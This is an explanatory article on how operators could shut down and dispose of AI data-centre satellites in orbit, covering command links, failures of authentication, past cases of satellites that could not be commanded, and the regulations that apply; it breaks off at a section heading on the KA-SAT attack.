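# Switching Off and Disposing of AI Computers That Nobody Can Reach

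## Computers in orbit and what it means to switch one off

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites, carrying computer processors powered by the satellite's own solar panels. Most current designs would run AI models that have already been trained and send the answers down to Earth, rather than train large models in space. In the right orbit, solar panels are in sunlight nearly all the time, and the operator doesn't have to wait for a grid connection. However, technicians can't go in and pull out a cable as they could in a data centre on the ground, so anyone who wants to stop a computer in orbit has to send it a command and rely on the equipment on board to carry it out.

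### What is flying and what is planned

AI computing in orbit already exists, on a very small scale. On 2 November 2025 the American company SpaceX launched Starcloud-1, a single-processor machine about the size and weight of a dormitory refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Its processor is an Nvidia H100, the kind of graphics processing unit (GPU) that AI companies install by the thousand on the ground. Starcloud-1 ran Google's language model Gemma and sent the responses to Earth. Its maker, Starcloud, reports that in December it became the first spacecraft to train a language model, though a tiny one. China has more machines in orbit, with 12 working satellites in its Three-Body Computing Constellation by May 2026, and had run Alibaba's Qwen3 model on them, according to the research group Forethought's *Will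 We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

Larger systems are still only planned. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would put its own AI chips on satellites in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. This orbit follows the line between day and night, so the solar panels almost always face the Sun. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, thinks the hard part will be booking launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* that Nvidia has shrunk a system of 72 GPUs to a third of its normal size for SpaceX's satellites, with a launch due in 2027.

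Those satellites belong to Starmind, by far the biggest of the plans. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies of American commercial satellites, authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million of them. They may fly at 500 to 1,002 km, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. That range is within low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 km where thin air slowly pulls satellites down. SpaceX had first asked to fly them as high as 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

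The licence requires SpaceX to deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The company intends to move much faster. On its *Starmind* page, it describes deploying thousands of satellites from as early as late 2027.

For comparison, SpaceX had launched a little over 10,000 of its Starlink internet satellites by March 2026, according to its FCC filing *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments of Space Exploration Holdings* (2026). In the same filing, SpaceX outlines how the million satellites might be spread out, with about half in sun-synchronous orbits and half in orbits tilted some 30 degrees to the equator. At the 120 kilowatts planned for the first design, a full constellation would supply 120 gigawatts of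 computing. Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts for all the data centres that companies will build on the ground by 2030. If each satellite works for five years, as Forethought assumes, a fleet of that size would retire 200,000 satellites a year, so operators would routinely switch some off every day.

It is uncertain whether orbital data centres will be profitable. Forethought puts today's launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram and estimates that orbital data centres would match the cost of ground ones at about $100, a price that depends on SpaceX reusing each of its new Starship rockets about ten times. Leaving aside any transformation that AI itself might bring, it expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. Chips that fail in orbit also stay out of service, and Forethought models a 9% annual loss of computing capacity, which leaves about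 62% after five years. Cooling is more disputed. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites a calculation that a single orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators, while Forethought finds that cooling hardware would take only 2 to 5% of the total cost. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a radiator of that area suits a plant drawing a hundred megawatts or more, and a 120-kilowatt satellite needs something on the order of 100 square metres.

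Few AI computers have flown in orbit, and only for short periods, so evidence on how to stop them has to come mostly from ordinary satellites.

### One satellite, part by part

A data-centre satellite with the dimensions of AI1, the first Starmind design, would stand 20 metres tall, with solar wings spanning 70 metres. It would supply its processors with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and would weigh about two tonnes, based on SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton. TechSpot compares AI1 to one rack of AI servers with wings, radiators and engines attached, and gives its altitude as 600 km. At that height, the satellite would circle the Earth every 97 minutes. Its dawn-dusk orbit would keep it in sunlight almost all the time, and a battery would power it through the short periods of shadow that occur in one season of the year.

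Engineers divide such a satellite into a platform and a payload. The platform supplies power, pointing, propulsion and communications. It includes the solar wings, battery, thrusters, antennas, laser terminals and a modest flight computer that runs them all. The payload does the satellite's job, and here it consists of the AI processors with their memory and storage. The flight computer and the AI computer can come from different companies, and SpaceX advertises that its satellites will take computing modules from any supplier. The division matters for shutdown because the payload gets its electricity from the platform. A platform that can cut the supply can stop the AI processors whatever software they are running, provided the payload cannot interfere with the platform.

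The operator sends commands to the satellite over the command link, which uses radio or lasers. Starmind will rely mainly on lasers, with radio as a backup. The satellite sends back telemetry, which is status data on battery voltage, temperatures, the current flowing to the payload, and the direction the satellite is pointing. Telemetry is the operator's only information about the satellite's condition, apart from what telescopes and radar can pick up from a distance.

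Remoteness alone does not make the satellite hard to stop. Suppose a company seals the same rack in a steel vessel and lowers it to the seabed, with a cable from shore to carry power and data. No technician can reach the rack without hauling up the vessel, but somebody on shore can open a circuit breaker, and the processors stop once any backup battery runs down. This works even if the rack's software has crashed, its receiver is broken, or an intruder has taken control, because the breaker is on land and does not depend on anything underwater working.

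A satellite has no power cable to unplug. It runs on sunlight, which nobody on the ground can interrupt, so every ordinary way of switching it off depends on parts on board: a receiver to pick up the command, a computer to accept it, and a switch to disconnect the power. Any of these can break. If the operator stops transmitting or a government closes the ground stations, the satellite stops receiving instructions but still has power.

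### Five meanings of "off"

On the seabed, opening the breaker stops computing and communication together, and operators on shore still control whether either restarts. In orbit, computing, communication and control over restarting can each end without the others, so "off" can mean that computation stops, that communication stops, that restart becomes impossible, that the stored models are erased, or that the hardware leaves orbit.

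Stopping the computation is the mildest way to switch off an orbiting computer. The operator tells the payload to end its jobs, or has the platform cut the payload's power, and the rest of the satellite keeps flying, steering and reporting. The models stay in storage. The operator can restart everything with one more command, but so can anyone else who gains control of the command link.

A satellite that has stopped transmitting to the ground may still be computing at full power. Its transmitter may have failed, or its antenna may point the wrong way, while its solar panels still power the processors and a job that the operator loaded earlier keeps running. From the ground, this can look just like a dead satellite. Starmind's satellites are to pass data to one another by laser, so one that has lost contact with its operator could still exchange work with its neighbours. If the command link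 has also failed, the operator can no longer send the satellite any orders.

A computer can lose the ability to restart while it is still running. A processor reads its start-up software when the power comes on and afterwards works from memory. If the operator destroys that software, or the cryptographic key that unlocks it, the current job continues, but the computer cannot start again once its power is interrupted. An ordinary power cut ends the job at once but leaves restart possible. The restart may even be automatic, since many computers are set up to start again when power returns.

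Erasing the stored models is appropriate when the concern is the model and the satellite itself is working properly, for instance after a theft or when a developer withdraws a model it now considers dangerous. The satellite can then receive another model. Erasure may not stop the old model immediately, because a running model is also held in the processors' working memory. Cutting the power clears the working memory but not the storage, so removing the model from the satellite completely requires both steps. Neither step affects copies on the ground or on other satellites.

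Leaving orbit is the slowest of the five outcomes. With the low-thrust electric engines common on satellites of this kind, the descent from 600 km takes weeks or months, and the satellite can keep computing because its solar wings deliver power for nearly all of that time. Re-entry brings about the other four outcomes only at the end, when the satellite burns up, and at least for that machine. Moving the satellite to an out-of-the-way orbit would not bring them about, since it would still have sunlight. SpaceX has asked for permission to use alternatives to re-entry for some of its satellites, and the FCC has deferred the decision. A satellite with dead processors, a dead radio and blank storage stays in orbit until drag brings it down, and it can no longer avoid objects in its path.

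An order to "shut down" is therefore incomplete until it names the outcome. Somebody trying to halt a harmful job needs the computation to stop within minutes and may not care where the hardware is next year, while an agency worried about collisions needs to know where the hardware is and hardly cares what it computes. If an operator wants all five outcomes, the sequence matters too. Ending the jobs, wiping the storage and steering the satellite down all require a working platform, and checking each step requires a working link, so the link should be among the last things shut off. An operator who starts by cutting off a misbehaving satellite's communications may contain it, but loses the chance to do anything more about it.

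### Failed shutdown and false shutdown

A shutdown system can go wrong in two ways. In a failed shutdown, the hardware keeps running after a valid order to stop. In a false shutdown, it stops without an order from anyone entitled to give one, because of a broken part, a software bug or an intruder. Whether an event counts as either depends on which of the five meanings of "off" applies. For example, if the operator orders the computation to end and the satellite only stops transmitting while its processors keep drawing power, the shutdown has failed, even though it may look successful from the ground.

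Measures against failed shutdowns tend to make false shutdowns more likely, and vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that a switch between the solar wings and the payload has a 1% chance of sticking when ordered to open and a 1% chance each year of opening by itself. If an engineer puts two such switches in series, opening either one cuts the power. The order then fails only if both stick, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance if they fail independently. But either switch can open by accident, so the yearly risk of a false shutdown roughly doubles, to 2%. If the engineer instead wires the switches in parallel, the current flows unless both are open. The yearly risk of a false shutdown is then about 1 in 10,000, and the risk of a failed one is about 2%.

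A satellite designed to stop more readily is less likely to keep running when it should stop, but more likely to stop when it should not. A receiver that checks incoming orders strictly rejects more forgeries, but it also occasionally rejects a genuine order that arrives garbled. A dead-man timer shuts the system down unless a valid signal keeps arriving. A shorter interval catches a lost satellite sooner, but it also trips the timer more often when a ground station has problems. Better parts can reduce both errors at once, so the trade-off applies only after engineers have settled the quality of the parts and are choosing the arrangement and thresholds.

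A mistaken shutdown on the ground loses some hours of work and requires a visit from a technician. On the example satellite, the harm is about the same if the operator can restart the payload by command, but if restart has become impossible, the operator loses the whole satellite. Operators therefore have good reason to make reversible shutdown easy to trigger and to protect permanent shutdown with safeguards, although each safeguard adds another way for a genuine shutdown order to fail.

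## Getting a shutdown command to the satellite

To switch off an orbiting computer, an engineer in the control room selects a command, and software turns it into a short string of bits. The string contains the satellite's address, a code for the action, and check digits that reveal transmission errors. A ground network carries it to a station with a dish antenna, which transmits it by radio when the satellite is in view. An antenna on the satellite picks up the signal, and a receiver turns it back into bits. A decoder checks the bits, along with any proof that the command is genuine, then passes the command to the flight computer or a switch. The command gets through only if every part of this chain works. If, for example, the chain had six parts that each worked 99% of the time, it would work about 94% of the time.

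### Where a command can get lost

A ground station can reach only satellites above its horizon, and a satellite in low Earth orbit spends most of the day below it. When the satellite is above the horizon, the dish still has to point at it accurately. A satellite at 700 km moves at 7.5 km a second. At a distance of 1,500 km, a beam half a degree wide is 13 km across, so an orbit forecast that is off by two seconds is enough to make it miss. Forecasts are least accurate when a satellite has just fired its thrusters unexpectedly, which is also a time when the operator may badly want to shut it down.

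Somebody may also jam the command by transmitting noise on the same frequency, which works if the noise drowns out the operator's signal at the satellite's receiver. From 700 km up, the satellite has a line of sight to everything within about 2,900 km of the point below it, so the jammer can be in another country. The operator can use a more powerful transmitter, or send the command from a different station once the satellite has moved out of the jammer's range.

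A narrow-beam antenna on the satellite collects a strong signal but has to face the station. If the satellite is tumbling, that antenna faces the station only for moments. Designers therefore add wide-beam antennas, often two on opposite sides, that receive from nearly every direction. They collect a weaker signal, which matters little for a shutdown command of a few dozen bytes, but they also let in more jamming. Where the coverage of the two antennas overlaps, the signals can cancel out, leaving blind spots called nulls.

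A command passes from the antenna to the receiver, which needs power to work, and then to the decoder. A decoder failure put Telstar 1, an early communications satellite owned by the American telephone company AT&T, out of service. It went into orbit on 10 July 1962, the day after the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion added to the natural radiation around the Earth, and the radiation damaged transistors in the satellite's command decoder. In November, Telstar 1 stopped responding to commands. AT&T's engineers worked out which circuits had degraded, modified the commands to get around them, and regained control in early January 1963, but they lost the satellite for good in February.

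### How long the operator has to wait

When all the equipment is working, the main delay is the wait for the satellite to come into view. In the sample layout in SpaceX's March 2026 filing, about half of Starmind's million satellites would fly near 700 km and the rest between about 950 and 1,000 km. A satellite at 700 km circles the Earth every 99 minutes. US rules require ground stations to keep their dishes pointed at least five degrees above the horizon, so a contact lasts only while the satellite is above that angle.

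Let R be the Earth's radius (6,378 km), h the satellite's altitude, and θ the angle at the Earth's centre between the station and the satellite when contact starts. Then

cos(θ + 5°) = R cos 5° / (R + h) = 0.898

which gives a θ of about 21 degrees. A satellite that passes directly overhead stays in contact for twice that angle, or 42 degrees out of 360, which takes about eleven and a half minutes. Most passes are off to one side and shorter, and the average is about nine minutes.

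A single ground station at 45 degrees latitude, roughly that of Milan or Minneapolis, can contact a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit about five times a day, for a total of some 45 minutes, or 3% of the day. The passes come in two groups, one around dawn and one around dusk, and one of the gaps between them lasts about ten hours. An order issued at a random moment waits nearly four hours on average for the next pass.

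From Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, the same satellite is visible on every orbit. But half of the Starmind fleet would have orbits tilted only 30 degrees to the equator, and those satellites would never come into view from Svalbard, or even from Reykjavik. An operator with both kinds of satellite therefore needs stations in several places.

A relay satellite shortens the wait further. A relay in geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 km above the equator, circles at the rate the Earth turns, so it stays in view of its ground station all day. The Earth blocks its line of sight to a satellite at 700 km for at most 40 minutes of each orbit the lower satellite makes. Two relays on opposite sides of the Earth would leave no gap in coverage.

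| Route to a satellite in a 700 km dawn-dusk orbit | Contact per day | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| One ground station at 45° latitude | about 45 minutes | about 10 hours |
| One ground station in Svalbard | about 2.3 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| One geostationary relay | at least 14 hours | about 40 minutes |
| Two geostationary relays on opposite sides | 24 hours | none |

In November 2026, NASA gave Viasat, SES and Astranis contracts to develop concepts for this kind of relay service, according to *Viasat, SES, and Astranis Win NASA Ka-band Relay Contracts* (Jewett, 2026). A relay is less useful when a satellite is out of control. It is at least 14 times as far away as a ground station would be, which makes its signal about 200 times weaker for the same transmitter and antennas. The satellite normally compensates by aiming a narrow-beam antenna at the relay, which it can't do while tumbling.

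### Lasers for nearly everything, radio as a backup

SpaceX plans to avoid long waits by sending commands through the constellation itself. According to the FCC's notice of the application, Starmind's satellites would send almost all their data by laser, to each other and to Starlink satellites, which connect to ground stations. A shutdown command would go up to a Starlink satellite, and other satellites would relay it to the target. At the speed of light, even a route halfway around the world takes a fraction of a second. If one satellite on the route fails, the network can reroute the command. The laser beams between satellites are also so narrow that they are very difficult to jam from the ground. In normal conditions, this is a much better command link than a handful of ground stations.

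The backup is radio in the Ka-band, a range of high frequencies that many communications satellites use. Competitors, including Viasat, objected that a million satellites transmitting in the band would cause interference. SpaceX replied to the FCC that it would use these radio links "only temporarily and sporadically", to troubleshoot the lasers on a particular satellite. The licence allows SpaceX to send commands at 28.6 to 29.1 GHz and receive telemetry at 18.8 to 19.3 GHz, for backup and emergencies only, according to CircleID. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must immediately suspend any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

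These terms are fine for repairing the occasional laser, since a command to one satellite takes seconds and will rarely interfere with other users. They are less suitable for an emergency stop. If another company's signal drowned out a shutdown command, SpaceX would have no right to make that company stop transmitting. SpaceX might also have to stop its own transmissions if commanding thousands of satellites by radio at once caused interference.

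Sending shutdown orders over the same network as customers' traffic becomes a problem when the network fails. A faulty software update to the network could cut satellites off from their operator while their processors carried on with jobs already loaded. An intruder who controlled the network could discard the shutdown orders. If someone were copying a stolen AI model off a satellite by laser, the operator could stop the copying by turning off the satellite's lasers, but no further orders could then arrive by that route. A satellite that starts to tumble loses all its laser links at once, however many it has, because each laser has to point very precisely at a moving neighbour.

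An independent radio path would let the operator shut off the lasers and still command the satellite. To be independent, the radio needs its own antenna, receiver, decoder and power feed on board, and its own ground stations and control software on Earth. A radio that shares a flight computer with the lasers will still work when a laser breaks, but not when the computer crashes. The receiver also has to stay on all the time, because one that the operator can turn on only by laser would be useless once the lasers failed. An always-on receiver would be compatible with SpaceX's promise of sporadic use, because receivers don't cause interference.

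Radio frequencies for a second command route to a satellite are hard to get. In the United States, frequencies for command links are largely unavailable to companies that don't also run a licensed communications service, according to *Spectrum Abundance for Weird Space Stuff* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The FCC decides exceptions case by case, and government and military users crowd many of the suitable bands. The think tank wants the FCC to open underused frequencies near 2.3 GHz to command links, and to let licensed satellites relay commands for other companies' spacecraft. Either change would make it easier for smaller operators of orbital data centres to get a second route.

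### Galaxy 15

Galaxy 15 was a television relay satellite in geostationary orbit, so its operator, Intelsat, could reach it at any hour. On 5 April 2010, it stopped responding to commands and began to drift east. Its receiver and transmitter still worked, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15*, and its payload was still relaying signals. Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to try to bring it back into service, as reported in SatNews' *Galaxy 15 'Zombiesat' Gone Wrong* (2010). In May, the company tried and failed to shut down just the payload (Space.com, *Attempt to Shut Down Zombie Satellite Galaxy 15 Fails*).

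Galaxy 15 was drifting towards other satellites that used the same frequencies. When it passed close to one, it could pick up signals meant for that satellite and broadcast them back to Earth, disrupting its neighbour's service. Intelsat worked out how to reroute signals during each of the 15 flybys, according to a Space News report, *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011). Twice, Galaxy 15 came within 0.4 degrees, or about 300 km, of a neighbour. None of the flybys caused a major disturbance, and Intelsat thought the episode had probably cost it less than $1 million. A spare satellite had taken over Galaxy 15's television customers. But Galaxy 15 also carried navigation equipment that the US Federal Aviation Administration used for air traffic over Alaska, and that service stopped when the satellite drifted too far.

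Galaxy 15 recovered because it ran out of electricity. It had stayed pointed at the Earth for months longer than the engineers expected, with its solar panels still supplying power. Once it lost that orientation, its battery began to drain. By mid-December, most of the payload had shut down for lack of power, according to TV Technology's *Galaxy 15 Successfully Rebooted*. On 23 December, the battery ran out, which reset the satellite's command unit (SatNews' *Intelsat… Control Gained Of Galaxy 15* (2011)). The panels drifted back into sunlight, and the satellite restarted and accepted commands for the first time in 262 days. The reset worked as its designers intended, according to *'Zombie' Satellite Comes Back to Life*, but Intelsat had no way to trigger it.

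Intelsat concluded that an electrostatic discharge, a spark from built-up charge, had corrupted the onboard software. It ruled out broken hardware because the reset had fixed the problem. Intelsat and the satellite's builder, Orbital Sciences, wrote software patches meant to keep the satellite responding to commands after another discharge, and to shut down the payload after 21 days without specific commands from the ground. If the satellite had carried that timer from the start and the discharge had not disabled it, the payload would have shut down in late April.

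### IMAGE

NASA launched the IMAGE satellite in March 2000 to study the Earth's magnetic surroundings. A routine contact ended normally on 18 December 2005, but controllers received no signal at the next one. NASA's *IMAGE Failure Review Board Final Report* (2006) describes how they sent commands blind, with no telemetry to show whether the commands had arrived. They ordered the satellite to turn on its transmitter, switch antennas and reboot its computer, and they raised the ground transmitter's power from 1 to 10 kilowatts. A station outside NASA's network found no signal either.

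Controllers then tested whether IMAGE was still receiving commands by ordering it to spin about 10% faster and asking a US Air Force observatory in Hawaii to measure its rotation. Bad weather delayed the measurement until the end of May, and it showed no increase. The review board took this as strong evidence that IMAGE wasn't receiving commands, though the satellite might have missed part of the long command sequence because of an antenna null.

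The board's best explanation was that radiation had tripped an electronic circuit breaker supplying both the receiver and the transmitter. IMAGE had an automatic system for resetting tripped breakers, but after a sudden trip, this type of breaker's status signal still showed it as closed, a fault missing from its documentation, so the system did nothing. An "off" command followed by an "on" command would have fixed it, but the receiver for those commands had no power. NASA discovered the fault in 2001 while investigating a similar failure on another satellite, when IMAGE was already in orbit. The board recommended a backup for the receiver's power switch. It also cited a rule then under discussion at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that would connect receivers permanently to the power supply and allow switches only on transmitters.

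The board saw one possible way to recover IMAGE, which was to wait for the eclipses of October 2007. The satellite would then spend up to 160 minutes at a time in the Earth's shadow, and this might drain the battery far enough to reset everything. There was still no signal after the eclipses, and the mission was over.

On 20 January 2018, Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in Canada, picked up one of the strongest transmissions he had seen, according to NASA. Ten days later, the agency confirmed that it came from the IMAGE satellite. The battery was fully charged, according to *Lost … and Found*, but NASA had to re-create the old software for operating the instruments. Another satellite tracker, Cees Bassa, searched his own recordings and found IMAGE transmitting in October 2016 but not in early 2014, according to Spaceflight101's *NASA’s Long Dead IMAGE Science Probe Found Alive by Satellite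 Trackers*. It had therefore been transmitting for at least 15 months before anyone noticed. A later eclipse had probably reset the satellite, which the 2007 eclipse had failed to do (American Scientist's *Satellite Lost and Found*). The Baltimore Sun (2018) reported that engineers still had no two-way contact with IMAGE in May 2018.

### What keeps running when commands stop arriving

On all three satellites, the fault blocked commands but did not cut off solar power. This can happen easily because a command has to pass through a series of delicate parts, while a running payload needs little more than electricity and a tolerable temperature.

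How each payload behaved without commands depended on its design. Telstar 1's solar cells couldn't run its relay equipment continuously, so engineers had to switch the equipment on by command for each session, and it was useless without commands. IMAGE's computer was programmed to reboot into a low-activity safe mode after 72 hours without a command. Galaxy 15's payload was set to run until someone turned it off, which nobody could do for more than eight months. An AI satellite with a long job loaded would keep running, as Galaxy 15 did, unless its designers chose otherwise.

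Three cases over half a century don't show how often this happens, and they are famous partly because they are strange. SpaceX reports only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. That is a good record, but the figure leaves out satellites that failed and have since burned up in the atmosphere. It also doesn't count satellites that stay active but can't be commanded, which are the worry with an AI payload.

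Operators regained control of Galaxy 15 after it lost power, and IMAGE probably restarted the same way, but a data-centre satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit rarely loses sunlight. At 700 km, it is never in shadow for more than about 20 minutes. If it lost its orientation, a 120-kilowatt payload would drain a battery sized for those 20 minutes, perhaps within an hour, and the processors would stop. If only its command link failed and it kept tracking the Sun, it would not lose power and reset, and the processors could run for years.

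## Stopping forged commands without locking out the operator

A satellite's receiver picks up any strong enough signal on its frequency, whoever sends it. If the satellite carried out every correctly formatted command, anyone with a dish, a transmitter and knowledge of the format could shut it down, or restart it after the operator had shut it down. Engineers therefore have the satellite check that each command is genuine. The check stops outsiders from shutting the satellite down, but it can also block a real shutdown order. If the satellite's key is damaged or its counter is out of step, it will reject the operator's commands as forgeries.

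### How a satellite recognises its operator

The operator and the satellite usually share a secret key, which is a long random number. Software in the control centre combines the command with the key to calculate a short string of bits, called a message authentication code, and sends it with the command. The satellite repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the two codes match, the sender had the key and nobody altered the command on the way. An eavesdropper can record the command and its code but can't work out the key from them.

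The code alone doesn't stop somebody from recording a genuine shutdown command and transmitting it again later. So each command also carries a number, one higher than the last, and the code covers that number too. The satellite stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any command whose number isn't higher.

For a shutdown command, authentication matters more than encryption, which hides the command's contents. An outsider who can send the command does more harm than one who can only read it.

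The alternative to a shared key is a pair of keys. The operator signs commands with a private key that never leaves the ground, and the satellite checks the signatures with a public key that cannot create them. Someone who copied the keys from a satellite, or from the factory that built it, could not forge commands with them. The drawback is that signatures can be too long to fit in a command. ML-DSA, a signature method that the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, needs at least 2,420 bytes per signature, while the command format that space agencies commonly use allows 1,024 bytes in all.

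### One shutdown command, field by field

That format comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members are 11 space agencies, including those of the United States, Europe, Russia and China. Its standard 355.0-B adds authentication to the format. A draft update, CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), sets out the rules, and a guide of the same name, CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), explains the reasons for them. With the settings that the guide recommends for commands, a 12-byte order to switch off the AI processors would look like this:

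| Field | Bytes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Frame header | 5 | The satellite's number, the channel, the frame's length and a counter for spotting lost frames |
| Segment header | 1 | Where on board the command should go |
| Security parameter index | 2 | Which key and settings the satellite should use |
| Sequence number | 4 | The number that prevents replays |
| Command | 12 | The order to open the payload's power switch |
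| Message authentication code | 16 | Proof that the sender had the key |
| Error check | 2 | Digits that reveal accidental damage |

The whole frame is 42 bytes long, including 22 bytes for authentication. At a slow rate of 4,000 bits a second, it takes less than a tenth of a second to send.

The satellite uses the error check to discard damaged frames and confirms that the satellite number is its own. It uses the security parameter index to find the right key in a stored table, recalculates the code and compares it with the one it received. Then it checks the sequence number. If the last accepted number was 5,120 and the satellite allows a gap of up to 100, it accepts a command numbered 5,121 but rejects a replay of number 5,119 and a genuine command numbered 5,300. Without the upper limit, a single command mistakenly numbered four billion would make the satellite reject nearly everything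 sent after it.

If both checks succeed, the command goes to the destination in the segment header. On some missions, that destination can be a circuit that operates a switch directly, without the flight computer. This route is good for an emergency shutdown because it still works when the flight software has crashed, as long as authentication doesn't run on the flight computer either.

By default, the authentication code does not cover the satellite's number. If several satellites share a key, a command recorded on its way to one might therefore also work on another. CCSDS advises constellation operators to include the number when calculating the code. The number is only ten bits long, enough for 1,024 satellites, so a fleet the size of Starmind would need another format.

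Starmind's commands would also pass through other satellites. Guidance from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, calls for authenticating commands on links between satellites and through relays, as well as on links from the ground. If the target satellite checks the operator's authentication code itself, a compromised relay satellite can discard a shutdown command but can't forge one.

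### Why there is no limit on wrong guesses

A cash machine can rely on a four-digit code because it blocks the card after a few wrong tries. NIST accepts 64-bit message authentication codes, half the length in the example, for systems that also limit failed attempts. CCSDS decided against such a limit for spacecraft because anyone could lock out the operator by sending a few bad commands.

Its satellites rely on a longer code instead. If an attacker can make N attempts and the operator will accept a probability p that one of them succeeds, the code needs at least

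t = log₂(N / p)

bits. CCSDS assumes that the attacker sends 64 commands a second for 48 hours, the longest it expects one key to stay in use, which gives N = 11,059,200. For p, it takes the chance that radio noise turns one command into another without the error check noticing. Depending on how noisy the link is, the answer is 78, 98 or 118 bits, and CCSDS rounds up to 128. The attacker's chance of success over the two days is then about 1 in 3 × 10³¹.

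The longer code adds eight bytes to each command and makes false shutdowns less likely without making failed shutdowns more likely. CCSDS also raised the recommended key length from 128 to 256 bits as a precaution against quantum computers. An intruder has little chance of guessing codes and keys of this length, and would do better to look for a satellite that doesn't check its commands, a flaw in the checking software, or a way into the control centre.

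### Landsat-7, Terra and the rules on command links

In its 2011 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described interference with two US government satellites that observe the Earth from about 705 km. Landsat-7 had at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008, and the first incident was discovered only after the second. Terra had at least two minutes in June 2008 and at least nine that October. Both times, the intruder completed every step needed to command Terra but sent no commands. The commission thought the methods were consistent with Chinese military writings, but it did not blame anyone for the incidents, and China denied involvement.

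NASA first issued a standard for protecting its spacecraft in 2019. The current version, *Space System Protection Standard* (2022), cites "command link incidents with civil space missions" without naming them. It also mentions experiments on spacecraft at the end of their missions, which found those without encryption or authentication particularly vulnerable.

The standard has six requirements. Projects must encrypt commands all the way from the control centre to the equipment that carries them out. If the main command link is encrypted, any backup link must at least authenticate commands. Staff must keep sensitive details secret, such as how the project handles keys and the bit patterns of critical commands. Spacecraft that use GPS must be able to cope without it. Projects must report unexplained interference and train people to report it. This matters because operators can easily miss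 an intrusion they aren't looking for, as apparently happened with Landsat-7 in 2007.

The standard allows lighter protection for some missions. Lower-priority spacecraft without propulsion may authenticate commands without encrypting them, and missions more than two million kilometres from Earth may relax the controls if they would be a serious burden and the threat is low. The standard applies to all NASA projects, but to contractors only as far as their contracts specify, so a company that launches its own orbital data centre doesn't have to follow it.

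US policy for commercial operators is mainly advisory. Space Policy Directive-5, which President Trump issued in 2020, recommends that operators protect a satellite against forged signals for its entire life, using measures such as authentication or tested encryption. It also recommends that they be able to regain control of a satellite after losing it. The FCC considered requiring encrypted command links for satellites with propulsion when it revised its debris rules that year, but decided not to.

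The European Union's NIS2 directive requires many companies that run ground systems for space services to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would from 2030 extend security duties to the satellites, including those of foreign companies that sell services in the EU. The European Parliament's industry committee backed the plan on 19 November 2026 and asked for its measures to be brought within NIS2 (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026)). But the Act also needs the agreement of national governments, which have just rejected another draft (SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026)).

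### Flaws in satellite software

Satellite makers long kept their software secret, so outsiders could rarely test it. For *Space Odyssey*, Willbold, Schloegel, Vögele and colleagues (2023) obtained the onboard software of Estonia's largely student-built ESTCube-1, the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, and the University of Stuttgart's Flying Laptop. They found several serious flaws in each satellite. The software often lacked proper access controls, and it also lacked protections that are normal on phones and laptops, such as keeping code separate from data. The researchers could take over the satellites and cut them off from ground control, according to a summary in CPS-VO's *Satellite Security Lags Decades Behind the State of the Art*. An intruder with that much control can shut down the computer and can also stop the operator from doing so.

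They also surveyed 19 professional satellite developers. Only a few said they encrypted their communications or used authentication to make sure only the ground station could talk to the satellite, according to the university's press release, reprinted by Space Daily. Many relied on outsiders not knowing how their systems worked.

These results are several years old, and three research satellites, the oldest launched in 2013, are weak evidence of how a company would protect a fleet worth billions of dollars. The survey was also small, though it does suggest that the problem wasn't confined to student projects.

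NASA's CryptoLib is a free software library that protects the link by applying the CCSDS security standard to commands and telemetry. In 2025, an automated analyser made by the security company AISLE found a serious flaw in the library's authentication code that had gone unnoticed for three years, according to AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*. The developers released a fix within four days.

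Other CryptoLib flaws from 2025 involved the handling of keys. One version did not check whether a set of security settings was in active use before relying on it, which might have let an intruder bypass the protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46673* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 4.9 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2025-46673* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, rates it at 9.9. Another flaw could corrupt the computer's memory during a key update (NVD's *CVE-2025-64096* (2025)), and in 2026 the developers fixed another memory error (Vulners' *CVE-2026-21900*).

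Ground software has had similar problems. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Milenko Starcik and Andrzej Olchawa of the German company VisionSpace described flaws in Yamcs and OpenC3 Cosmos, two programs that operators use to command spacecraft.

None of these flaws is known to have disabled a satellite, and developers can fix them once they are found. A control centre can install a fix in minutes, but a satellite has to receive it over the link that the flaw affects. If the update goes wrong, the operator may be unable to send another.

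### The attack on KA-SAT

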